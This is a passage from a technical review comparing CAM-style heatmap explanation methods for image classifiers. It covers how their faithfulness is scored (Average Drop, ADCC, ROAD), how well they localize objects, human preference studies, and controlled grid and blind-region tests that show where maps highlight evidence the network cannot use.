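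Larger maps don't fully explain Score-CAM's low Average Drop. On VGG-16, Poppi and colleagues measured a drop of 26.1% for Score-CAM and 32.9% for Grad-CAM++, even though Score-CAM's maps were less bright (20.3% against 26.3%). Score-CAM evidently finds a compact region on which VGG-16's confidence stays high. The test doesn't show whether the network relied on that region alone when given the whole image.

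Ablation-CAM is less open to this objection, since it removes channels inside the network while the test hides pixels.

### A meaningless map with an excellent score

Poppi and colleagues invented Fake-CAM to show how easy it is to exploit Average Drop. Its heatmap is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, where it is 0. The map explains nothing, because it is the same for every image, class and network.

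Because the explanation map is almost identical to the original image, Fake-CAM's Average Drop was 0.15% on VGG-16 and 0.38% on ResNet-50, better than any real method. It also raised confidence on 45.5% of the images with VGG-16 and 47.5% with ResNet-50. Changing one corner has a tiny effect that is about as likely to raise confidence as to lower it, so a method can score near 50% on Increase in Confidence without any insight into the network.

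The paper states that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both Average Drop and Increase in Confidence for all six networks. Its results support this for Average Drop but contradict it for Increase in Confidence, where Score-CAM reached 47.9% on ResNet-101 and 47.7% on ResNeXt-101, compared with 44.0% and 42.4% for Fake-CAM.

The deletion test, where lower is better, does expose Fake-CAM, which scored 0.329 on VGG-16, while Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM scored 0.111 or less. The insertion test, where higher is better, was less reliable, since Fake-CAM scored 0.357 and Grad-CAM only 0.196. The other two teams that measured insertion on VGG-16 reported far higher scores for Grad-CAM, so the Grad-CAM maps for this network may have been faulty.

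To prevent such exploits, Poppi and colleagues combine three quantities in one score, ADCC:

- Coherency, $C$, is the correlation between the original heatmap and a new one computed from the explanation map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It is high if the heatmap barely changes when the method sees only what it highlighted.
- Complexity, $X$, is the average value of the heatmap. It is low for a small or faint map.
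- Average Drop, $D$, is the measure defined above, written as a fraction.

ADCC is their harmonic mean, with the last two reversed so that higher is better:

$$\text{ADCC}=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C}+\dfrac{1}{1-X}+\dfrac{1}{1-D}}$$

A harmonic mean is close to zero if any of its terms is close to zero. For Score-CAM on VGG-16, the values $C=0.938$, $X=0.203$ and $D=0.261$ give an ADCC of 0.817. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its score is close to zero. ADCC is a percentage in the table.

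| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.5 | 75.7 | 81.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.0 | 74.2 | 77.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 78.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.6 | 74.6 | 75.6 |

Score-CAM ranks first on four networks and Grad-CAM on the other two. On the four larger networks at the bottom of the table, the best and worst methods are about three points apart, while their Average Drops differ by 19 to 24 points. Penalizing bright maps removes most of the advantage over Grad-CAM.

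ADCC has its own biases, however. Its complexity term penalizes large maps, even when the network relied on the whole scene and a faithful map should be large. Its coherency term rewards stability, and Fake-CAM's maps are perfectly stable.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, found a map that also gets a misleadingly good ADCC score. Their HalfCAM is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1, so the explanation map is the original image at half strength, which networks still recognize well. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, its Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

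This follows from the formula. A constant map has a coherency of 1, and HalfCAM's complexity is about 0.5. If confidence did not fall at all, ADCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 1), or 75%, which is about what Grad-CAM++ gets on ResNet-50.

### ROAR and ROAD

Masked images differ from the images the network was trained on. The ROAR test ("remove and retrain") addresses this by removing the highest-ranked pixels from the training images as well, then training a new network on them. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels carried important information. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and the test measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels rather than what the original network used.

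ROAD, or "remove and debias", needs no retraining. It fills each removed pixel with a noisy mixture of its neighbours, so the gap blends into its surroundings. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that it also addresses data leakage in earlier tests, where the removal itself can give away information about the image. The version that Domeniconi and colleagues use removes pixels in both orders and takes the difference:

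$$\text{ROAD}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k}\big(p^{\text{least}}_k-p^{\text{most}}_k\big),\qquad k=20\%,\,40\%,\,60\%,\,80\%$$

Here $p^{\text{least}}_k$ is the class probability after removing the least important fraction $k$ of the pixels, and $p^{\text{most}}_k$ is the probability after removing the most important fraction. If the first averages 0.7 and the second 0.2, the score is 0.5.

HalfCAM and Fake-CAM rank nearly all pixels equally, so the two orders are arbitrary and the difference should be close to zero. In the experiments, the meaningless maps did get low ROAD scores. Brightening a map doesn't raise its score either if the pixel ranking stays the same. When Domeniconi and colleagues took the eighth root of a Grad-CAM++ map, its ROAD score remained 0.71.

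They also checked each measure against two sets of artificial images where they had a reference for a good heatmap. Average Drop had the lowest correlation with that reference on both sets. This result is a stronger reason to distrust Average Drop than Fake-CAM or HalfCAM, because it came from real explanation methods that weren't designed to fool the measure.

ROAD doesn't measure how bright a map is, so a focused map and a diffuse one with the same ranking get the same score. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore replaced Average Drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula and called the result ARCC. The eighth-root map fell from 0.83 to 0.63 on ARCC. Their results for three of the successors, on 1,000 ImageNet images, come from the shallowest stage of each network. Swin-Tiny is a vision transformer, and the other three networks are convolutional.

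| Network | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

LayerCAM was the best of the three on all the convolutional networks, as expected in early layers. Scores varied widely between images, with standard deviations of about 0.3. With 1,000 images, the uncertainty in each average is about 0.01, so LayerCAM's lead on ResNet-18 is not due to sampling chance. The lead may not hold for a particular image, however.

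Most of that lead disappeared when the researchers multiplied each early map by the same method's maps from the deeper layers. On ResNet-18, Grad-CAM++ rose to 0.51 and Score-CAM to 0.54, while LayerCAM rose only to 0.55. As in Poly-CAM, the deeper maps make up for the single weight that Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM give each channel.

A good ROAD score can still be the product of tuning. Kaczmarek and colleagues tested 11 heatmap methods on a photograph of a cat and a dog, with "cat" as the class and DenseNet-161 as the network. The individual methods scored between −0.101 and 0.172. The best version of MetaCAM, which combines several maps, scored 0.393. (These scores use half the difference between the two orders, so they are not on the same scale as those of Domeniconi and colleagues.)

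MetaCAM tries several thresholds for how many pixels to keep and chooses the one with the highest ROAD score, so the same test is used both to produce the map and to evaluate it. On one image, adding a map of random noise to the combination raised the score from 0.295 to 0.314. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that noise forces the method to keep only the pixels on which the real maps agree most, but with a single image the increase could equally be due to chance.

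### Recent comparisons

Papers on newer methods still often report the older measures. *Fusion-CAM*, from March 2026, compares its method with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and others on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and MobileNet, using Average Drop, Increase in Confidence, insertion and deletion. Sahar and colleagues tested ADAPT-CAM on ImageNet and on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, and described its results as competitive with or better than those of established methods.

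Eshghi and colleagues concluded from their review that evaluation remains fragmented, and they declined to combine scores from incompatible tests. The figures above support that decision, since Grad-CAM's Average Drop on ImageNet with VGG-16 ranges from 40% to 66% depending on who measured it and how they masked the images.

Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, look for a small set of channels that is enough to keep the predicted class when all the other channels are set to zero. They use a technique for finding bugs in software, which splits the channels into groups, discards a group if the prediction stays the same without it, and continues with smaller groups until removing any remaining channel would change the prediction. Each remaining channel then gets a weight proportional to the drop in the class score when it is removed, much as in Ablation-CAM.

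On 2,000 ImageNet images and eight networks, DD-CAM beat seven other methods in 15 of 18 comparisons of faithfulness. Each comparison used an average over a group of networks. However, DD-CAM's maps can leave out evidence that the network used. If two dogs activate different channels and either dog is enough for the prediction, the search may discard one dog's channels. The map would then show only one dog, and the network's confidence might not drop.

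## Localization tests and human judgments: do the maps cover the object?

Localization tests compare a heatmap with a box or outline drawn by hand around the object. They don't alter the image, so they avoid the main weakness of masking tests, but they measure agreement with people rather than with the network. Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and LayerCAM each located objects better than Grad-CAM in the papers that introduced them. The evidence is strongest for LayerCAM. Grad-CAM++'s lead depends heavily on a brightness threshold. The evidence that the newer methods find more objects of one class is almost entirely example pictures.

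### Overlap, pointing and energy

To measure overlap (also known as intersection over union), the tester picks a threshold and keeps only the pixels where the heatmap exceeds it. If the labelled box has area $B$, and $N_{\text{in}}$ of the remaining pixels lie inside it and $N_{\text{out}}$ outside, then

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{N_{\text{in}}}{B+N_{\text{out}}}$$

Localization accuracy gives each image a yes-or-no result. The tester draws the tightest box around the largest connected bright region and counts the object as found if that box and the object's annotated box overlap by at least 0.5. Top-1 localization also requires the network's top class prediction to be correct.

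The pointing game checks only whether the brightest pixel falls inside the labelled box. Wang and colleagues extended it to an energy-based form, which is the share of the heatmap's total value that lies in the box:

$$\text{energy}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\text{box}}L^c_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}L^c_{ij}}$$

The table applies the three measures to an imaginary photograph of a boat. The photograph is divided into 100 cells, and the box covers 20 of them. All cells not mentioned have a value of 0.

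| Heatmap | Overlap, threshold 0.25 | Pointing game | Energy in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell of the box at 1 | 0.05 | Hit | 100% |
| Whole box at 1 | 1.00 | Hit | 100% |
| Whole box at 1, 20 background cells at 0.5 | 0.50 | Hit | 67% |
| 30 cells of water outside the box at 1 | 0 | Miss | 0% |

A map with a single bright cell gets a perfect score on two of the measures, because neither penalizes a map for missing most of the object. If the network recognizes boats by the water, the last map is the faithful one, even though it fails all three tests.

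### Grad-CAM++ and the choice of threshold

Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured overlap on PASCAL VOC 2012 with a VGG-16 they had fine-tuned on the same dataset. They used validation images in which at least one of the network's top five classes had a labelled box.

| Threshold | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The Grad-CAM++ paper applies the same threshold to Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ for fairness, but this favours the method with brighter maps. Grad-CAM++'s lead grows as the threshold rises, which the paper takes as a sign that Grad-CAM's maps have lower values in general. At a high threshold, a faint map keeps only a small region, even if it ranks the pixels just as well.

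The effect could be large enough to explain much of the difference between the methods in the table. Suppose we took the square root of every value in a Grad-CAM map. The ranking of the pixels would stay the same, but the region above 0.5 in the new map would be the region above 0.25 in the old one. Grad-CAM's overlap at 0.5 would rise from 0.16 to 0.28, the same as Grad-CAM++'s score. The square root changes nothing at a threshold of 0, where the two methods are almost equal. We can't check the middle row because the table doesn't include Grad-CAM's overlap at a threshold of 0.0625. We therefore can't tell from the table whether Grad-CAM++ places its maps better or mainly makes them brighter. If each method uses its best of the three thresholds, Grad-CAM++ leads by 0.05.

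Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, argue that a fixed threshold is misleading because the ideal value depends on the data and the network. They score each method at its own best threshold. In practice, someone has to choose that threshold on other images, and this can affect the results more than the choice of method. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), CAM located 69.5% of the birds in a standard collection when the threshold was chosen using validation images with hand-drawn boxes, but 28.0% when the boxes came from selective search, which proposes object regions automatically.

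### Score-CAM and energy inside the box

Wang and colleagues tested the energy-based form on 500 ImageNet validation images. They excluded images where the object filled more than half the picture, since almost any map would do well on those, and kept only images with a single box for the target class.

| Method | Energy in the box |
|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 63.7% |
| Mask (learns which region to hide) | 56.1% |
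| Grad-CAM++ | 49.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 44.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 42.4% |
| Plain gradient | 41.3% |
| RISE | 36.3% |

A uniform map would score the percentage of the image that the box covers, which could be anything up to 50% here. Without the average box size, it is hard to tell how far Grad-CAM's 48.1% is above that baseline.

Measuring the share of a map's energy inside the bounding box favours maps with high contrast, whereas overlap at a fixed threshold often favours bright ones. If a map has the value 0.8 inside the box and 0.4 over an equal area outside, 67% of its energy is in the box. Squaring every value raises this to 80% without changing how the pixels rank.

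Contrast may have helped Score-CAM against Grad-CAM++, whose maps Poppi and colleagues measured as brighter. Contrast explains Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM less well, because Grad-CAM's maps were the faintest of the three on VGG-16 and still had the least energy in the box. However, Score-CAM did slightly worse than Grad-CAM in the FD-CAM comparison on VOC 2007, which used the ordinary pointing game.

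### LayerCAM on boxes and outlines

Jiang and colleagues designed LayerCAM for localization and segmentation (outlining an object pixel by pixel). *Region-CAM* quotes their ImageNet localization results and adds a segmentation test on VOC 2012 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, often with many objects. The segmentation columns give the average overlap with hand-drawn outlines, with a ResNet-38 and the best threshold for each method.

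| Method | ImageNet, top-1 localization | ImageNet, top-5 localization | VOC 2012 validation, overlap | COCO validation, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | – | – | 45.3% | 20.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 43.6% | 54.0% | 42.8% | 26.2% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.4% | 56.4% | 41.4% | 25.5% |
| LayerCAM | 47.2% | 58.7% | 52.3% | 31.4% |
| Region-CAM | 51.7% | 64.3% | 58.4% | 36.4% |

LayerCAM beat Grad-CAM by 3.6 points on top-1 localization and by 9.5 points on VOC segmentation. Its finer grids would be expected to help segmentation more, because they matter more for an outline than for a box. The segmentation gain was also reported by researchers promoting a competing method, who had no reason to overstate LayerCAM's performance.

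Grad-CAM++ did slightly worse than Grad-CAM in both segmentation tests, even with each method at its own best threshold. CAM needs global average pooling, so it should match Grad-CAM at this network's last layer. However, the two differ by six points on COCO, which suggests that their maps differed in some other way, such as the layer or the scaling.

Results from separate papers are even harder to compare. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, Selvaraju and colleagues reported an error that corresponds to a top-1 accuracy of about 40%. Shi and colleagues' reported error corresponds to about 38%, and Jiang and colleagues gave an accuracy of 43.6%. The difference between the highest and lowest of these figures is larger than LayerCAM's lead over Grad-CAM.

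LayerCAM's advantage also depends on tuning the threshold. When *Region-CAM* averages top-1 localization over all thresholds from 0 to 1, LayerCAM scores 27.3%, between Grad-CAM (26.6%) and Grad-CAM++ (28.9%). On the VOC training images, the same kind of average is 26.6% for LayerCAM and 26.8% for both CAM and Grad-CAM++. *Region-CAM* attributes LayerCAM's results to different layers highlighting different points as important, which leaves few points bright after fusion.

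This average is a questionable basis for ranking methods. It changes if software brightens a map, and it gives weight to thresholds nobody would choose. For a user who can tune the threshold, the score at the best threshold matters more. A user who borrows a threshold from another method may lose the whole benefit of LayerCAM.

An occlusion test in *Region-CAM* hid every pixel above 85% of the heatmap's maximum, so the hidden area differed between methods. VGG-16's top-1 accuracy fell from 70.0% to 62.5% with Grad-CAM, 65.3% with Grad-CAM++ and 68.5% with LayerCAM. LayerCAM's smaller drop could mean that the regions it marked most strongly mattered least, but it could also reflect a smaller hidden area, because a map with a few scattered peaks has very little above that threshold. In the deletion test by Englebert and colleagues, which removed the same number of pixels for every method, LayerCAM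 did best.

### CAM against newer methods under equal tuning

Choe and colleagues asked whether methods for finding objects from whole-image labels had improved since CAM. They tested five newer methods, but none of the four successors to Grad-CAM. The five methods change how the network is trained, for example by hiding random patches or erasing the most distinctive part of the object so that the network learns to use the rest. In published results, top-1 localization had risen from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 62.3% on the bird collection.

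Choe and colleagues suspected that much of this came from uneven tuning, since some teams had chosen settings by looking at test results. They gave each method 30 random settings and the same labelled validation images, across three networks and three image collections. They also scored only the map for the correct class, so that better classification would not count as better localization.

The gains disappeared. In the version of the results reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), CAM had the highest overall average, at 61.2%, while the other methods ranged from 59.2% to 60.9%. One of them beat CAM on ImageNet by 0.2 points.

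A model trained directly on ten boxed images per class, which the six methods used only for tuning, localized objects on ImageNet better than any of them. Another simple baseline is a blurred spot in the centre of the image, which uses no network. According to *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), the extended version of the study, methods with randomly chosen settings were very likely to do worse than this spot on the bird images.

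In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, TS-CAM, a later method that uses a vision transformer, located 90.2% of the birds, compared with 70.4% for CAM. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, 66.8% versus 64.1%.

The study is relevant to Grad-CAM's successors mainly as a warning about evaluation methods. Most of the localization results above come from teams testing their own proposals, and tuning can easily produce differences of two or three points.

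Choe and colleagues also proved that some objects cannot be located from whole-image labels. A threshold can separate an object from its background only if every part of the object is at least as strongly associated with the class as any part of the background. In their example, photographs of ducks show water more often than feet, so water is better evidence for "duck" than feet are. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. So if a classifier has learned these associations correctly, a faithful map of it will fail the localization test.

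### Several objects of the same class

The best-known claim for Grad-CAM++ is that it highlights all the dogs in a picture where Grad-CAM highlights only some. Chattopadhyay and colleagues support it with the footprint argument and a few photographs. Wang and colleagues also argue from example pictures. They say that Grad-CAM tends to capture one object, while Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM capture them all, and that Score-CAM's maps are more focused. Desai and Ramaswamy also rely on pictures for Ablation-CAM.

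Later reviews have generalized from these examples. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) says Grad-CAM++ "significantly outperformed" earlier methods on such images. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) makes the stronger claim that neither CAM nor Grad-CAM can highlight several instances of an object in one image.

If two dogs in an image look alike, they activate the same channels to the same degree, so any method with one weight per channel makes them equally bright. One dog can appear fainter than the other only if the dogs activate different channels and those channels have different weights.

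However, *Multi-scale discriminative Region Discovery for Weakly-Supervised Object Localization* (2019), which proposes another heatmap method, says Grad-CAM++ still fails on images with several objects of one class, especially when the objects are small.

No published study seems to have counted how many instances of an object each method finds, and most of the usual measures could not detect a difference in that number. Localization accuracy counts an image as correct if the predicted box matches any one of the labelled boxes. The pointing game needs only one bright pixel in one box, and its energy-based form does not penalize a missed instance. In any case, Wang and colleagues' 500 images had only one box each.

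Of these measures, only overlap penalizes a map for missing some of the objects, because its denominator includes the area of every labelled box of the class. If an image contains two dogs of equal size and the map covers only one, the overlap cannot exceed 0.5. Grad-CAM++'s higher overlap than Grad-CAM on VOC 2012 is therefore the closest its paper comes to a numerical test of whether the maps cover every object. But the scores combine images with one object and images with several, and they also depend on the threshold applied to the map.

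Segmentation has the same advantage. Sheep usually appear in groups, and *Region-CAM* reports an overlap for them on the VOC training images of 55.9% with Grad-CAM, 57.6% with Grad-CAM++ and 75.2% with LayerCAM. For people, who also often appear together, Grad-CAM++ did much worse than Grad-CAM (29.1% against 41.1%). These results show no general gain from Grad-CAM++ on classes that come in groups, but they do not fairly test the footprint argument, because global average pooling already prevents small footprints from fading. A fair test would need a network with a fully connected head, such as VGG-16, and a count of the objects each method finds when all methods highlight the same total area.

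### Good localization without faithfulness

When Selvaraju and colleagues replaced each gradient in Grad-CAM with its absolute value, the localization error on ImageNet fell slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%. The change treats evidence against a class as evidence for it, which should make the map a worse account of the decision. A likely reason for the lower error is that most ImageNet photographs have one prominent object, so a map that highlights anything prominent tends to cover it.

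Wang and colleagues also found that Score-CAM maps located the object well for a VGG-16 that classified only 22.0% of images correctly. A map can therefore cover the object even when the network mostly fails to recognize it. The maps became more focused after fine-tuning raised accuracy to 90.1%, and Wang and colleagues suggest using this change to monitor training.

Better localization can even reduce faithfulness, as it did for the multi-layer method of Zhang, Zhang and Wang, whose tighter maps cut away useful background. The method beat the weakest of five others by more than 7% on top-1 and top-5 localization and by more than 9.85% on energy in the box, but trailed by up to 2% on the network's confidence.

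### Which maps people prefer

Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed heatmaps to 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning. They used all 250 ImageNet validation images from five classes that they chose because VGG-16 recognized them especially well. For each image, participants saw the photograph, the class name and two explanation maps, without knowing which method had produced which. They chose the map that better described the object or answered "same". Each image was worth one point, divided according to the share of votes.

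Desai and Ramaswamy ran a similar study of Ablation-CAM with 10 people, and its points also add up to 250.

| Study | New method | Grad-CAM | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++, 13 people | 109.69 | 56.08 | 84.23 |
| Ablation-CAM, 10 people | 130.8 | 62.8 | 56.4 |

In both studies, the new method won about two-thirds of the votes, excluding answers of "same". People therefore tended to prefer the newer maps, although Grad-CAM++ received less than half of all the points. The studies can't be used to rank Grad-CAM++ against Ablation-CAM, because each compared its own method with Grad-CAM.

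Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM++ inspires more trust in the network. But the participants judged how well a map described the object, and they could not know what the network had used. A hand-drawn outline of the object would probably win such a vote, despite containing no information about the network.

More trust is also not always desirable. Selvaraju and colleagues examined a network that relied on face and hairstyle to identify nurses. Even for a network like this, people asked which map best describes a nurse might well prefer one that covers the whole person. The Grad-CAM++ study could not reveal this kind of failure because it used only classes on which the network was nearly always right.

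Desai and Ramaswamy also asked people to name the class that a map explained. Participants were right 73.6% of the time with Ablation-CAM and 65.4% with Grad-CAM. In a similar test by Fu and colleagues, the slope version of Ablation-CAM scored almost the same as Grad-CAM.

Asking people to name the class from a map is a better test than asking which map they prefer, because a map that mixes up two objects will mislead them. The test still favours maps that look right to a person. If a network identifies a horse by a copyright mark, people will guess wrongly from a faithful map but correctly from one that highlights the horse's body.

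### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

In medicine, a heatmap is often meant to show a doctor where the disease is, so agreement with an expert's outline is useful in itself. Saporta, Lungren, Rajpurkar and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, October 2022) compared heatmaps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, with radiologists' outlines of abnormalities on chest X-rays. They aimed to measure how accurate and reliable such maps are before clinicians depend on them, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*.

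All seven methods did worse than human experts who marked the same images. Grad-CAM generally located abnormalities better than the other six, so the supposed improvement in Grad-CAM++ did not hold for these images. The gap between Grad-CAM and the experts was widest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes. A coarse final-layer grid would produce that pattern. LayerCAM's finer grids might narrow the gap, but LayerCAM was not among the seven methods.

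Low overlap between the heatmap and the outlined disease on an X-ray has two possible causes. The explanation may be at fault because the heatmap misrepresents what the network used, or the heatmap may be correct and the classifier at fault because it relied on something other than the disease, such as a tube that doctors had inserted to treat it. The outline can't distinguish these causes, but composite images built to have a known answer can at least rule out some places where the network could have found its evidence.

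## Controlled tests in which the right answer is known

In a controlled test, the tester first ensures that part of an image cannot affect the class score, either by cutting the network's connections to that part or by filling it with content that carries no information about the class. The tester then computes a heatmap. Any brightness in that part is an error, even if the map looks sensible to a person.

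LayerCAM passes the strictest of these tests. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM all fail it because they also highlight a second object of the target class when it is in the cut-off part of the image. Passing is only a minimum standard, because the tests don't check whether a map is right about the parts that the network can use.

### Image grids and separate classifiers

Rao and colleagues arranged ImageNet photographs in 2 × 2 grids, using only photographs that the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. A method's score is the share of the heatmap's positive values that falls in the correct photograph. A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. They used the grids in three settings:

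- In the Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), which Böhle and Schiele had devised earlier with Mario Fritz, the network processes the whole grid and pools its outputs into one score per class. The four photographs show different classes, and the map for each class should highlight only its own photograph.
- In DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the classifier. The score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three.
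- In DiPart, each photograph still has its own classifier, but the convolutional layers process the whole grid, so pixels just across a border can have some influence.

The right answer in GridPG is not fully known, because if a grid contains two breeds of dog, the features of one can raise the score of the other, and a faithful map would then highlight both. DiFull rules this out. In DiFull and DiPart, the bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, which exposes any method that highlights dog-like features whether or not the network used them.

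One channel that responds to dogs illustrates the effect of the repeated class. Suppose its activation is 1 on both dogs and 0 on the other two photographs, and the classifier receives only the top-left part. The gradient is then 1 on the top-left dog and 0 everywhere else. LayerCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, so it highlights only the top-left dog and scores 1. The other methods give the channel a single positive weight, however they compute it, so both dogs are equally bright and the score is 0.5.

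Results on trained networks largely matched this example. At the final layer of VGG-11 and ResNet-18, LayerCAM localized almost perfectly in DiFull. Every other CAM method highlighted both copies of the class and so did worse than in GridPG. DiPart gave similar results, so the failure does not depend on cutting every connection. Rao and colleagues published the scores as box plots, which show the pattern clearly but not the exact gaps between methods.

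### What GridPG shows about negative evidence

LayerCAM did well in DiFull but not in GridPG. At the final layer of VGG-11, Grad-CAM localized well, but most other CAM methods, including LayerCAM, localized poorly for about half of the images. Ablation-CAM probably did better than the rest. In a later comparison of seven networks, Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM were the two CAM methods whose scores rose most between the input and the final layer.

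A likely reason is that Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM can give a channel a negative weight. For example, the grid for "dog" might also contain a truck, and some channels that respond to the truck probably lower the "dog" score. In Grad-CAM, these channels cancel any weak positive response in the truck's photograph. Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and LayerCAM cannot subtract these channels, so the weak responses remain in the map.

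Rao and colleagues applied gradient times input to the final layer's feature maps and added up the channels, which gives the HiResCAM map. This differs from LayerCAM only in keeping the negative gradients, yet it localized about as well as Grad-CAM in GridPG and almost perfectly in DiFull. Separate weights for each location therefore solve the problem of the repeated class, and the negative gradients that LayerCAM discards seem to help with the other classes.

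### How much depends on the layer

Rao and colleagues ran all the methods at the input, a middle layer and the final layer, because a map is easier to get right at the final layer than at the pixel level.

Almost all of Grad-CAM's lead over pixel-level gradients came from the choice of layer. In GridPG, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one) localized about as well as Grad-CAM when applied at the final layer. At the input, where the three colour channels take the place of feature maps, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM highlighted edges in all four photographs, and their median score was below 0.25, the score of a uniform map. LayerCAM's input maps were weak and noisy.

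Part of the final layer's advantage may be that its maps are coarse. When Rao and colleagues blurred pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps, the results resembled those of final-layer Grad-CAM much more closely. They ranked the images by how well each method localized them and compared the rankings. On VGG-11, blurring with a window 129 pixels wide, on grids of 448 × 448 pixels, raised the rank correlation between the two methods from 0.34 to 0.80. On ResNet-18, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.63.

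In DiFull, LayerCAM localized almost perfectly at every layer, while the methods with one weight per channel highlighted disconnected photographs even at the final layer, where they work best. Moving to another layer therefore does not fix the error caused by using one weight per channel, although the choice of layer strongly affects how well CAM maps separate different classes.

The longer journal version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), confirmed these patterns on more networks. It tested seven, including VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, and measured localization at different depths in each. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM localized poorly until close to the final layer, whereas gradient times input and Integrated Gradients improved steadily with depth.

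The journal version also added layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind Relevance-CAM. With one set of rules, it localized better than every other method at every depth. However, Rao and colleagues made it fail DiFull without changing any of the network's outputs. They inserted a layer with two extra units that add up the activations from the disconnected photographs, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. The two cancel in the next layer, but a propagation rule that follows only positive contributions sends nearly all the relevance through the positive unit to those photographs, which have no influence on the outputs. This change would not affect LayerCAM, because its gradients depend only on the function that the later layers compute, which stays the same.

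Rao and colleagues call good localization in DiFull necessary but not sufficient for a good method. At the input, for example, LayerCAM localized perfectly in DiFull but poorly in GridPG. Its DiFull score was perfect because the gradient is zero in any part of the image that isn't connected to the output being explained. A map that multiplied each gradient's size by a random positive number would score just as well in DiFull.

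### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the same weakness by making a network blind to part of a single image. They began with a theorem about Grad-CAM in a very small network, which consists of one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a rectifier, max pooling and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of each feature map are zero. The filters and the remaining weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map at any location satisfies

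$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert$$

Here $h\times w$ is the size of a feature map before pooling, and $h'\times w'$ is its size afterwards. The symbol $m$ stands for the image patch under the filter, and $\lVert m\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The bound is above zero for any patch that isn't all black, including patches in the half of the image that the network cannot use.

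The theorem is weaker than it may sound. With random weights, the sum over channels at a given location is equally likely to be positive or negative. The final ReLU sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average over random networks is above zero even though about half of them give that location a value of zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also covers only untrained networks with a single linear layer. They note that a single linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet, but a ResNet pools each feature map before that layer, so it cannot have zero weights for one half of the map and non-zero weights for the other.

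The two-dog example shows the same thing without relying on random weights, so it also applies to trained versions of this small network. If the upper and lower halves of an image contain the same patch, Grad-CAM highlights both copies equally, although the network uses only one of them.

To test a realistic network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a modified VGG-16 on ImageNet. They fixed the first dense layer's weights at zero for the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last feature maps. Some pixels in the corresponding part of the image can still influence the score, because the receptive fields of the remaining rows extend into it. Only the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, have no influence. The network still classified 66.5% of validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeros.

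They then made two sets of 100 test images with an animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the invisible part. For one set, they joined pieces of two ImageNet photographs. For the other, they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another. They squared the heatmap's values, added them up in the invisible part and in the whole image, and took the square root of each sum. The table gives the first result as a percentage of the second.

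| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

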